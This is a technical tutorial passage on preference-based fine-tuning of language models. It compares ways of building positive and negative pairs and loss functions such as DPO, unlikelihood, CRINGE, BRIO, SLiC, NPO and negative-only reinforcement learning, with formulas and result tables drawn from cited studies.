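$$P_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P_+(y \mid x)}{P_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

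In the earlier case, 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives use bullet points. If bullet points are unrelated to anything else in the replies, then with $\beta = 1$ the odds of a bulleted reply rise by a factor of (0.8 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.2), or about 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is about 5 billion. Real training stops long before then, but the formula helps explain how DPO could turn nearly every word into a heading in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. A feature that is equally common in the positives and negatives has a factor of one, so its odds stay the same.

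### Random pairs, and best against worst

The simplest rule is to sample two replies and let the label function decide which one is better. Many developers instead sample about five and pair the reply with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. Xiao and colleagues compared the two rules on four models. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before DPO | Two samples | Best and worst of five |
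|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chats | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chats | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

Choosing from five samples helped every model, though Mistral-7B hardly gained. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose slightly to 46.9% with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0% with 60.

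The decline came from the negatives. With 400 samples per prompt and the best one always as the positive, the result depended on where the negative lay in the distribution of rewards:

| Reward of the negative | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

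Using an average reply as the negative worked almost as well as using one two standard deviations below the mean, the level Xiao and colleagues recommend. Pan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, in which pairing the best reply with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. The negative did harm only when it was extremely bad or nearly as good as the positive.

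It is less clear why the very worst replies do harm. Xiao and colleagues argue that large reward gaps saturate the DPO loss and leave little to learn. But the reward model's scores only determine which replies form a pair. The loss is computed from likelihoods, so a large reward gap need not saturate it. The worst of 400 replies may instead be broken in some obvious way, so the model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

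### Is a better positive worth more than a wider gap?

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the positive's quality from the effect of the contrast within the pair. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on replies that a reward model had sorted into five levels. In the larger of their two datasets, with 41,633 prompts, they first kept the best reply as the positive and varied the negative. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate ranged only from 33.6% with the second-best reply to 36.5% with the worst. When they instead kept the worst reply as the negative and varied the positive, the win rate rose from 25.8% with the second-worst reply to 36.5% with the best.

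The second comparison is ambiguous because a better positive also widens the gap. In a further experiment with a roughly constant average gap, better positives still added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When only the negatives changed, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Geng and colleagues started from the same model and reached a different conclusion. Across their pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better positives helped only until they were about as good as the output of the model being trained. In another test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, on replies from weaker models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the positives lowered the average to 56.1, but DPO on the same positives with worse replies as negatives raised it to 64.5, so the contrast must have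 contributed something that the positives alone did not.

The two findings are compatible if Pan and colleagues' poorer positives were much worse than what Tülu could already write, which seems likely, though they did not measure it. A reasonable rule is to use positives that are at least as good as the model's typical output and clearly better than the negatives. Once that gap is clear, looking for even worse negatives has little value.

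These experiments measure general helpfulness, and a developer removing a specific fault has to care more about the negatives. In the formula above, an insult loses probability only if it is more common among the negatives than among the positives. Another result from Pan and colleagues makes the same point. They considered pairs with fixed positives and negatives sampled afresh from the current model, with no label function to select the bad ones. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has about the same weight, and the average push from the negatives is zero:

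$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\bigl[\nabla \log P(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_y \nabla P(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A developer who takes positives from a stronger model and treats every reply from the current model as a negative loses most of the benefit of the negatives, because their effect cancels out and leaves approximately ordinary fine-tuning on the positives with a KL penalty. In the experiments, this kind of DPO reached 37.6% on one dataset and 19.0% on the other, while fine-tuning reached 35.8% and 18.7%. A label function prevents the cancellation by keeping only the faulty samples as negatives.

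### Near-identical pairs

One way to isolate a fault in a bad output is to pair that output with a minimally edited version that corrects it. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer with as few changes as possible. They used the original as the negative and the revision as the positive. In one example, the original miscounts the Parisian restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects the number to three.

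They compared these pairs with two alternatives. In one, GPT-4-turbo judged which of two answers from Llama was better. In the other, it wrote a new answer from scratch to serve as the positive. Overlap is the share of tokens that the two answers have in common, and the last two columns give the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers:

| Pair | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
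|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The APO-zero loss separately raises the likelihood of the good output and lowers that of the bad one. Each figure comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored best on the test itself, so all the figures are probably too high.

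GPT-4-turbo wrote the positives in both of the last two rows. Revising an answer worked better than writing a new one, by 5.6 points with DPO and 9.4 with APO-zero. This is good evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. But with plain DPO, the revisions did worse than ordinary pairs of Llama's own answers, though on a later version of the test the revisions and ordinary pairs were about equal, at 5.05 and 5.20 points. Revision therefore seems to need a suitable loss.

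The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests. They overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two separate Llama answers overlapped with each other. GPT-4-turbo had instructions to make the answers clearer and more engaging as well as more correct. In the restaurant example, it added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

When the fault is narrow, the good output can match the bad one more closely. If a model overuses the name "Elara", for example, a program could replace the name throughout a story and leave everything else unchanged. But the replacement has to vary from story to story, or the model will learn a new stock name.

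### Selecting pairs by two gaps

With a large set of pairs, the developer can also choose which ones to train on. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the same pair can rank high by one common selection rule and low by another. One rule favours pairs with a large gap in reward, because the better reply is obvious. The other favours pairs with a small gap in the model's own preference, because the model has not yet learned the difference.

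They combined the two in a score:

$$M = \lvert r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) \rvert - \lvert \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) \rvert$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the language model's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. The pair's score is high when the two outputs differ clearly in $r$ but little in $\hat r$.

The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. With absolute values, the pair scores 6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Without them, it would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 and rank near the top. Click instead selects negatives that the language model prefers to their positives. This makes sense when the labels are reliable, because the language model is most clearly wrong on those pairs. With a noisy reward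 model, strong disagreement may instead mean that the label is wrong.

Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and compared them with a random 40%. Training on the selected pairs raised Llama-3-8B's score by 2.5 points more on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 more on Arena-Hard, another test of chat replies. For Gemma-2-9B, the advantages were 6.2 and 7.1 points. Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs also beat a model trained on about 60,000 unselected ones, by 2.3 and 3.4 points. The smaller set drew on prompts that the model had rewritten, so selection may not explain the whole gain. The constant in $\hat r$ also needs tuning. When it is close to zero, the score reduces to the reward gap, and when it is very large, only the model's own preference counts.

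### Hard pairs: discard them or train differently?

Two outputs can be close in one of reward, likelihood and wording but far apart in another. For example, "You are stupid" and "You are forgiven" are close in wording but far apart in reward. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with similar ratings tended to be further apart on a measure of meaning, though they suspect the measure was at fault.

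Discarding close pairs can help because DPO can lower the probability of both outputs when the positive and negative are alike. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, summarise earlier work in which removing pairs with similar internal representations prevented this better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. But they argue that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the positive more likely and the negative less likely. It then moves the weights in a direction combining the successful changes, so close pairs can influence training without being used in a loss such as DPO's.

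Pang and colleagues propose a simpler method, MixDPO, for pairs that are close in rating. It sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to ordinary fine-tuning on the positives of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about an eighth of the dataset, and ignores their negatives. They compared it with DPO on all pairs and with SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs:

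| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 20.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 16.6% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, but on Arena-Hard it was worse than DPO for Llama and about equal for Mistral. The gain for Llama was also fragile. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced its AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.4% to 6.5%, and a threshold of 1.5 reduced the score to 3.8%. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth to simulate noisy ratings, the score fell to 8.7%, below plain DPO. They tuned the learning rate for MixDPO but used ready-made models for most of the alternatives, which may explain some of MixDPO's lead.

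The hard pairs also may not have contributed information about preferences. Pang and colleagues note that the final stage of fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long replies, and these AlpacaEval scores adjust for length. Fine-tuning on any good replies might have had a similar effect.

Filtering did no better in their experiments. When they removed pairs with similar internal representations, Llama scored 8.1% with 90% of the pairs left and 6.2% with half left, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. So neither discarding hard pairs nor fine-tuning on them is reliably better. The reason a pair is hard matters more. If the label function barely distinguishes the outputs, the label may be wrong, and discarding the pair loses little. If the outputs differ by one clearly insulting word, the label is sound and the pair is worth keeping, with a loss that keeps the positive's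 probability from falling.

### Pairs chosen for rarity as well as quality

Choosing the highest-reward reply every time tends to make outputs more alike, because the reward model often favours the same kind of reply. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change the pairs to counteract this and leave the DPO loss as it is. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

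1. Sample a batch of outputs and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the outputs near the top of the reward range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting $\rho$ gives the width of each pool as a percentage of the range.
3. Take the rarest output in the top pool as the positive and the most common one in the bottom pool as the negative.

Rarity can mean a low probability under the model or the use of words that few other samples contain, or a language model can judge it. If the rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the method would choose a rare story with a reward of 7.5 as the positive over a predictable one with a reward of 10. At $\rho = 0$, the method pairs the best output with the worst.

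In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented characters with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Diversity is the number of distinct values divided by the number of outputs in the correct format, averaged over the three attributes. "Fresh" means that the model generated new pairs throughout training:

| Training | Diversity | Correct format | Reward-model score |
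|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, fresh | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO more than doubled the diversity with almost no loss of quality. The comparison with the untrained model probably understates the gain, because fewer than half of that model's outputs counted, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

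Open-ended writing involved more of a trade-off. When the model listed five keywords for a story, DivPO with $\rho$ at 30% was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward. The original Llama model then wrote a paragraph from each set of keywords:

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
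| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

The standard version doesn't train against stock phrases in otherwise good outputs. A well-written story about "Elara" goes into the top pool, so it can never be the negative. The character experiment avoided this because every correctly formatted output had the same reward. Lanchantin and colleagues put all of these outputs in both pools, so one with a common name could be the negative even if nothing else was wrong with it. They also added random pairs of correctly and incorrectly formatted outputs to keep quality from falling.

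### When every sample is bad, or every one is good

Some prompts yield no pairs because their sampled outputs are all good or all bad. With 20 samples per prompt, a model that fails 1% of the time will produce no bad output for 82% of prompts, and one that fails 90% of the time will produce no good output for 12%.

When every sample is bad, the developer can draw more, or have a person or a stronger model revise one. Revision is better if nearly all samples fail, and it keeps the rest of the text similar. A stock refusal is easier to produce, but using it for many prompts teaches the model to evade. Pairing a bad output with a worse one can improve general quality, as Geng and colleagues found, but it also raises the relative probability of an output that still has the fault.

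When every sample for a prompt is good, it is safest to leave that prompt out of contrastive training, because pairing the best sample with the worst would train the model against an acceptable reply. The samples can still be used for ordinary fine-tuning or, if the model repeats itself, in pairs chosen for rarity.

There is less evidence on how many pairs to take from each prompt. In Click, increasing the number from one to five did not generally reduce toxicity. Xiao and colleagues and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took one pair per prompt. Sampling five to twenty outputs per prompt and taking one pair from them is a sensible start. A developer with spare computing time will probably gain more from adding new prompts than from taking more pairs from the old ones.

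| Rule | Purpose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two random samples, ordered by the label function | Low sampling cost | Too little difference to learn from |
| Best against worst of about five | A clear difference in quality | The model learns the scorer's biases |
| Positive close to the negative in likelihood | Protects fluency | The positive may lose probability too |
| Large reward gap, small gap in the model's preference | Concentrates on what the model has yet to learn | Depends on the scorer and on tuning |
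| Output against its minimal revision | Isolates the fault | Needs a good reviser and a suitable loss |
| Rare good output against common bad one | Keeps outputs varied | Lower quality if the pools are too wide |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the positives of hard pairs | Avoids training against doubtful negatives | Results depend heavily on the threshold |

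## The loss functions compared

After choosing the pairs, the developer chooses a loss, which determines how strongly each training step raises or lowers the probability of each output and when it stops. Most of the losses below date from 2019 to 2024. Researchers first tested them on models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-2 and BlenderBot, so the scores from those tests are outdated, though the formulas still apply.

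The gradients are easiest to read in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token and then converts into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The gradient of a loss with respect to $z_v$ gives how strongly, and in which direction, the loss pushes that logit. Training changes weights that all tokens share, so the logit's actual change differs somewhat from this push.

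### Losses on single tokens

Unlikelihood training penalises one bad token $c$ at one position with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

A training step lowers the logit of $c$ in proportion to $p_c$ and raises the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $p_v\,p_c/(1-p_c)$. Suppose $c$ is "stupid", which has a probability of 0.10 after "You are", while "right" has 0.35. The loss is 0.105, the downward push on "stupid" is 0.10, and the upward push on "right" is 0.039. The loss never switches off, but the downward push shrinks with the token's probability, so at 0.001 it is a hundredth of what it was at 0.10.

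Welleck and colleagues added this penalty to ordinary training on the correct token. The penalty multiplies ordinary training's downward push by

$$1 - \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

for all tokens except the correct one and $c$. With the weight $\alpha$ at 1, the factor turns negative once $p_c$ exceeds 0.5, and tokens that have nothing to do with the fault start to rise.

The simplest version treats all the earlier words in a passage as bad tokens, because models repeat themselves too much. The model's top choice for the next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. But when there are many bad tokens, their penalties can work against each other. If one bad token has a probability of 0.6, its penalty pushes another bad token up 1.5 times as hard as that token's own penalty pushes it down.

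Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, identified this problem and replaced the penalty with a direct comparison between the correct token and the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c} e^{\,z_c - z_{\text{correct}}}\Bigr)$$

This loss does not push the logits of unrelated tokens up or down. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, 50.9% of four-word sequences were repeats after ordinary training, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood training and 0.8% after training with this loss. In human text, 1.1% were repeats. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on perplexity as minor. Perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on passages of 512 tokens, but it rose from 26.0 to 64.0 on passages of 50 tokens, while unlikelihood training never raised it above 27.4.

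The comparison requires a correct token at each position. That is available when the training text is good and the fault is repetition, but an insult comes with no word-by-word correction. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model supply one. At each position of a bad output, the method takes the model's few most probable tokens, leaves out the bad one, and samples a stand-in positive from the rest:

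$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,z^- - z^+}\bigr)$$

The push down on the bad token and the push up on the alternative are both equal to $p^-/(p^- + p^+)$. If the bad token is "stupid", at 0.10, and the sampler picks "right", at 0.35, the push is 0.10/0.45, or 0.22. With "kind", at 0.17, it is 0.37. The push shrinks as the bad token becomes less likely relative to the alternative, but it never reaches zero. The alternative may also be unacceptable, since a chatbot that is likely to produce one insult may be likely to produce others.

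Both unlikelihood and CRINGE also push down harmless words when a developer applies them to every token of a bad reply. In "You are stupid", the three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Unlikelihood pushes them down in those proportions, so the harmless "are" gets eight times the push of "stupid". CRINGE also pushes "are" down by at least 0.8, because no alternative can have a probability above 0.2. Ordinary training on good text then has to restore the probabilities of the harmless words. Welleck and colleagues' penalty on repeated phrases avoids most of this problem, because a program can locate the bad tokens. Fewer than 1,500 updates with this penalty reduced repetition substantially.

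Adolphs and colleagues also trained in rounds, adding the model's own newly labelled replies to the training data each time. Two rounds worked better than one on all three tasks: open-ended dialogue, giving safe replies and avoiding contradictions.

### Ranking whole outputs

The hinge loss in Click, which compares the total log-likelihoods of two outputs, came from 2022 work on summarisation by Zhao and colleagues, who called the approach sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They compared it with three alternatives: a hinge whose target margin grows with the difference in quality, a hinge over a whole ranked list, and a loss that maximises the expected quality of the candidates. On four summarisation datasets, the plain hinge improved word overlap with human summaries by 4.3% over fine-tuning, and the others improved it by 3.5% to 3.6%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that ranking outputs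 correctly matters more than matching the size of the quality differences, though the four losses gave similar results.

The list version is the loss that Liu and colleagues had introduced in BRIO. They sort the candidates $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ from best to worst and compute

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BRIO}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr), \qquad f(S) = \frac{\log P(S \mid x)}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

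where $|S|$ is the length in tokens. The required lead grows with the difference in rank, so first place must beat fifth by four times as much as it beats second. Each pair that falls short pushes the better candidate's score up and the worse one's down by the same amount. With five candidates and all ten pairs falling short, the best gets four pushes up and the worst four down, while the pushes on the middle one cancel. Training stops for a pair once it has its required lead.

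After this training, the model gave the better of two summaries the higher probability 79.6% of the time, up from 54.8%. But a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, only score them. The ranking loss barely constrains the probabilities of individual tokens, so Liu and colleagues added the ordinary loss on human summaries. The model did best when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the ordinary one, with a word-overlap score of 47.8, compared with 44.3 for the original model. At 1,000 times the weight, the score fell to 46.8.

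The ranking can come from any measure of quality. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks each candidate summary by its similarity to the others, on the idea that a detail found in only one is more likely to be invented.

### DPO

DPO starts from the reinforcement learning objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use the known solution to that objective, in which the best possible model is

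$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then assume that the probability of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies and cancels, as it did in RePULSe. What remains is

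$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

with the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}}\,\bigl[\nabla \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log P(y^- \mid x)\bigr]$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, the fraction is the weight that reduces the influence of old pairs. Without this weight, every pair would keep affecting the model at full strength, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model trained that way could degenerate.

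The bracket contains a positive part, which pushes the good reply up, and a negative part, which pushes the bad reply down with the same weight, so the two can be studied separately. Wang and colleagues, in their work on negative learning, checked at intervals during training whether each part was moving the model towards the replies it would eventually give. On prompts like those in the training data, the positive part contributed most of this movement. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part contributed more at first and the negative part more later. Removing the negative part early in training or the positive part late in training lowered the win rate, so each part was useful even when it moved the model away from its final replies. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative beat standard DPO on all three models tested, the largest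 of which had 8 billion parameters.

### One pair under the hinge and DPO

Take a negative with a log-likelihood of −40 nats and a positive at −45, so the bad reply is ahead by 5 nats, or about 148 times as likely. Set the hinge's target margin to 20 and DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, and let the reference model be the model as it stands. The table follows the pair as the positive gains on the negative:

| Gain of the positive | Its lead | Hinge loss | Hinge weight | DPO loss | DPO weight |
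|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 25 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 21 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weights show how the push changes within each column, but not which loss trains faster, because DPO also multiplies its weight by $\beta$ and common optimisers rescale the updates.

The DPO loss starts at 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, for every pair. If the positive had started 100 nats behind the negative, the first row would show the same DPO loss and weight, but the hinge loss would have started at 120 and stayed above zero until the positive was 20 nats ahead. DPO therefore rewards improvement over the reference model, whereas the hinge loss requires a fixed absolute lead.

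After a gain of 4 nats, the DPO loss has fallen by a quarter, but the negative, the insult, is still 2.7 times as likely as the positive. A developer who watches only the training loss would see good progress and miss this gap. The weight is still 0.40, so training would continue to raise the positive relative to the negative, but a pair with a large enough starting deficit could lose most of its weight before the positive caught up. With a starting deficit of 50 nats, the weight would be down to 0.007 by the time the two replies were equally likely.

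### Controlling a difference, not a level

Neither loss depends on where the two log-likelihoods lie, only on the distance between them. A gain of 20 nats on the pair above can come about in very different ways:

| What moves | Negative | Positive | Change in the negative's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the negative | −60 | −45 | About 485 million times lower |
| Only the positive | −40 | −25 | None |
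| Both fall | −80 | −65 | More than $10^{17}$ times lower |
| Both rise | −35 | −20 | About 148 times higher |

The hinge loss is 5 and the DPO loss is 0.127 in every row. In the last row, training has made the bad reply more likely, yet this still counts as a success under both losses. BRIO's ranking loss has the same property, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

Because no probability can exceed one, a positive that leads by 20 nats guarantees that the negative's log-probability is at most −20, or about two in a billion. This loose bound would meaningfully limit a three-word insult that starts at −3.2, but it has no effect on a long reply that starts at −40, already below the bound.

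A developer who wants bad outputs to have a low absolute probability therefore can't judge success by the loss or the margin. The developer should log the likelihoods of the positive and the negative separately during training, and stop or change the settings if the negative's likelihood is rising. The final measure of success is still the share of bad outputs in new samples. If the negative's likelihood doesn't fall, the developer can add a term that penalises it directly, as APO-zero does.

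### Why length matters

A sum over tokens usually grows more negative with length, so the order of two outputs can depend on whether the loss uses a sum or an average. Suppose the negative at −40 has 40 tokens and the positive at −45 has 90. Their averages are −1.0 and −0.5 per token. The hinge loss uses the sums, which put the positive 5 nats behind. BRIO with $\alpha = 1$ uses the averages, which put it half a nat per token ahead. If BRIO's required lead is smaller than that, the pair adds nothing to its contrastive loss.

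A given margin also requires a smaller average change per token in longer replies. A 20-nat change averages one nat per token in a 20-token reply, but 0.1 nats in a 200-token reply. Long pairs can therefore reach the hinge's target, or lose most of their weight in DPO, before any single token has become much less likely. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes the difference in starting points but not this length effect, because the changes still add up over the tokens.

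Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens makes a one-word fault count for less in a longer reply. If training lowers only the probability of "stupid", from 0.1 to 0.0001, the summed log-likelihood falls by 6.9 nats whatever the reply's length. The average falls by 2.3 nats per token in a three-token reply but by only 0.07 in a 100-token reply. To reach a fixed average margin in the longer reply, training has to change many harmless words as well. For narrow faults, summing the log-likelihood and using pairs of replies of similar length seems the better choice.

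In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the hinge, with a target margin of 1 nat, to human judgements of summaries that other models had written. The loss fell, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Even at the best checkpoint they averaged 41.0 words, compared with 23.6 before training and 27.1 for human-written summaries. Training on the model's own samples was stable, with summaries of about 38 words. The team suspects that outputs unlike the model's own caused the instability. The rest of the increase may come from the judges' preference for longer summaries, since the model beat an older reinforcement learning system by 66% to 34% in human comparisons but was about equal after adjusting for length.

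Training on sums can also correct a model's length bias. Systems that search for the most probable summary usually divide each candidate's sum by its length, because the raw sum favours the wrong candidates. In the 2022 SLiC experiments, leaving out that step lowered a fine-tuned model's score by 5.2%. After SLiC training, leaving it out changed the score by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Negatives alone: gradient ascent and NPO

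If the aim is to make bad outputs rare, a developer might drop the positives and train on the negatives alone. The plainest way is to minimise the negative's log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, hence the name. Its weight is always 1, and its loss has no lower limit.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied it as a way to make a model forget particular training texts. Performance collapsed quickly, and the models ended up writing gibberish. Their remedy, NPO, is DPO with the positive left out:

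$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,P(y^- \mid x)^{\beta}}{P(y^- \mid x)^{\beta} + P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, NPO gives the negative a weight of 1 at its starting log-probability of −40 nats, the same as in gradient ascent. The weight drops to 0.24 by −60 nats and to 0.04 by −80. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and NPO approaches gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. NPO's loss can't go below zero.

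Unlike a margin loss, this loss falls only if the negative itself becomes less likely. But it measures the negative's likelihood relative to the reference model's, so it still sets no absolute level for that likelihood. Two insults that start at log-likelihoods of −3 and −40 nats lose weight at the same rate as they become less likely.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, NPO's shrinking weight slows the model's movement away from its starting point. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so taking ten times as many steps adds a roughly constant amount.

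Gradient ascent and NPO were both tested on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The model first learned all 200 and then had to forget some. It passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. With 1% of the data to forget, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then rapidly got worse. With 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. With suitable weights on the two losses, this combination also worked for forgetting 50% and even 90% of the data.

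The ordinary training improved both the forgetting and the model's other answers, until its weight became too large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary training preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. The positive responses in DPO were less effective at this. When the positive response was "I don't know", the models started giving that reply to common-sense questions too.

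### Negative-only reinforcement learning

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested negative-only training on mathematics. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems, and a program checked the final answers. One reinforcement learning run trained only on the correct solutions and another only on the wrong ones.

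They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, they drew $n$ solutions per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four solutions, one of them right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
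|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Wrong, plus correct at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

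GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each solution against the others for the same problem. Training on wrong solutions alone cut the share of wrong single attempts on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, nearly as much as the full methods did. It also preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer when given many attempts, which training on correct solutions reduced. The advantage at 256 attempts is less certain, because the result on MATH only equals the untrained model's, and AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is a difference of two problems.

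It may seem odd that lowering the likelihood of wrong solutions works here when gradient ascent destroyed the models in the forgetting experiments. The difference lies in how often each token gets a push. The table shows the average downward push on the logit of a token in a bad output, for different current probabilities:

| Probability of the token | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
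| Unlikelihood, $p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Gradient ascent on fixed texts, $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
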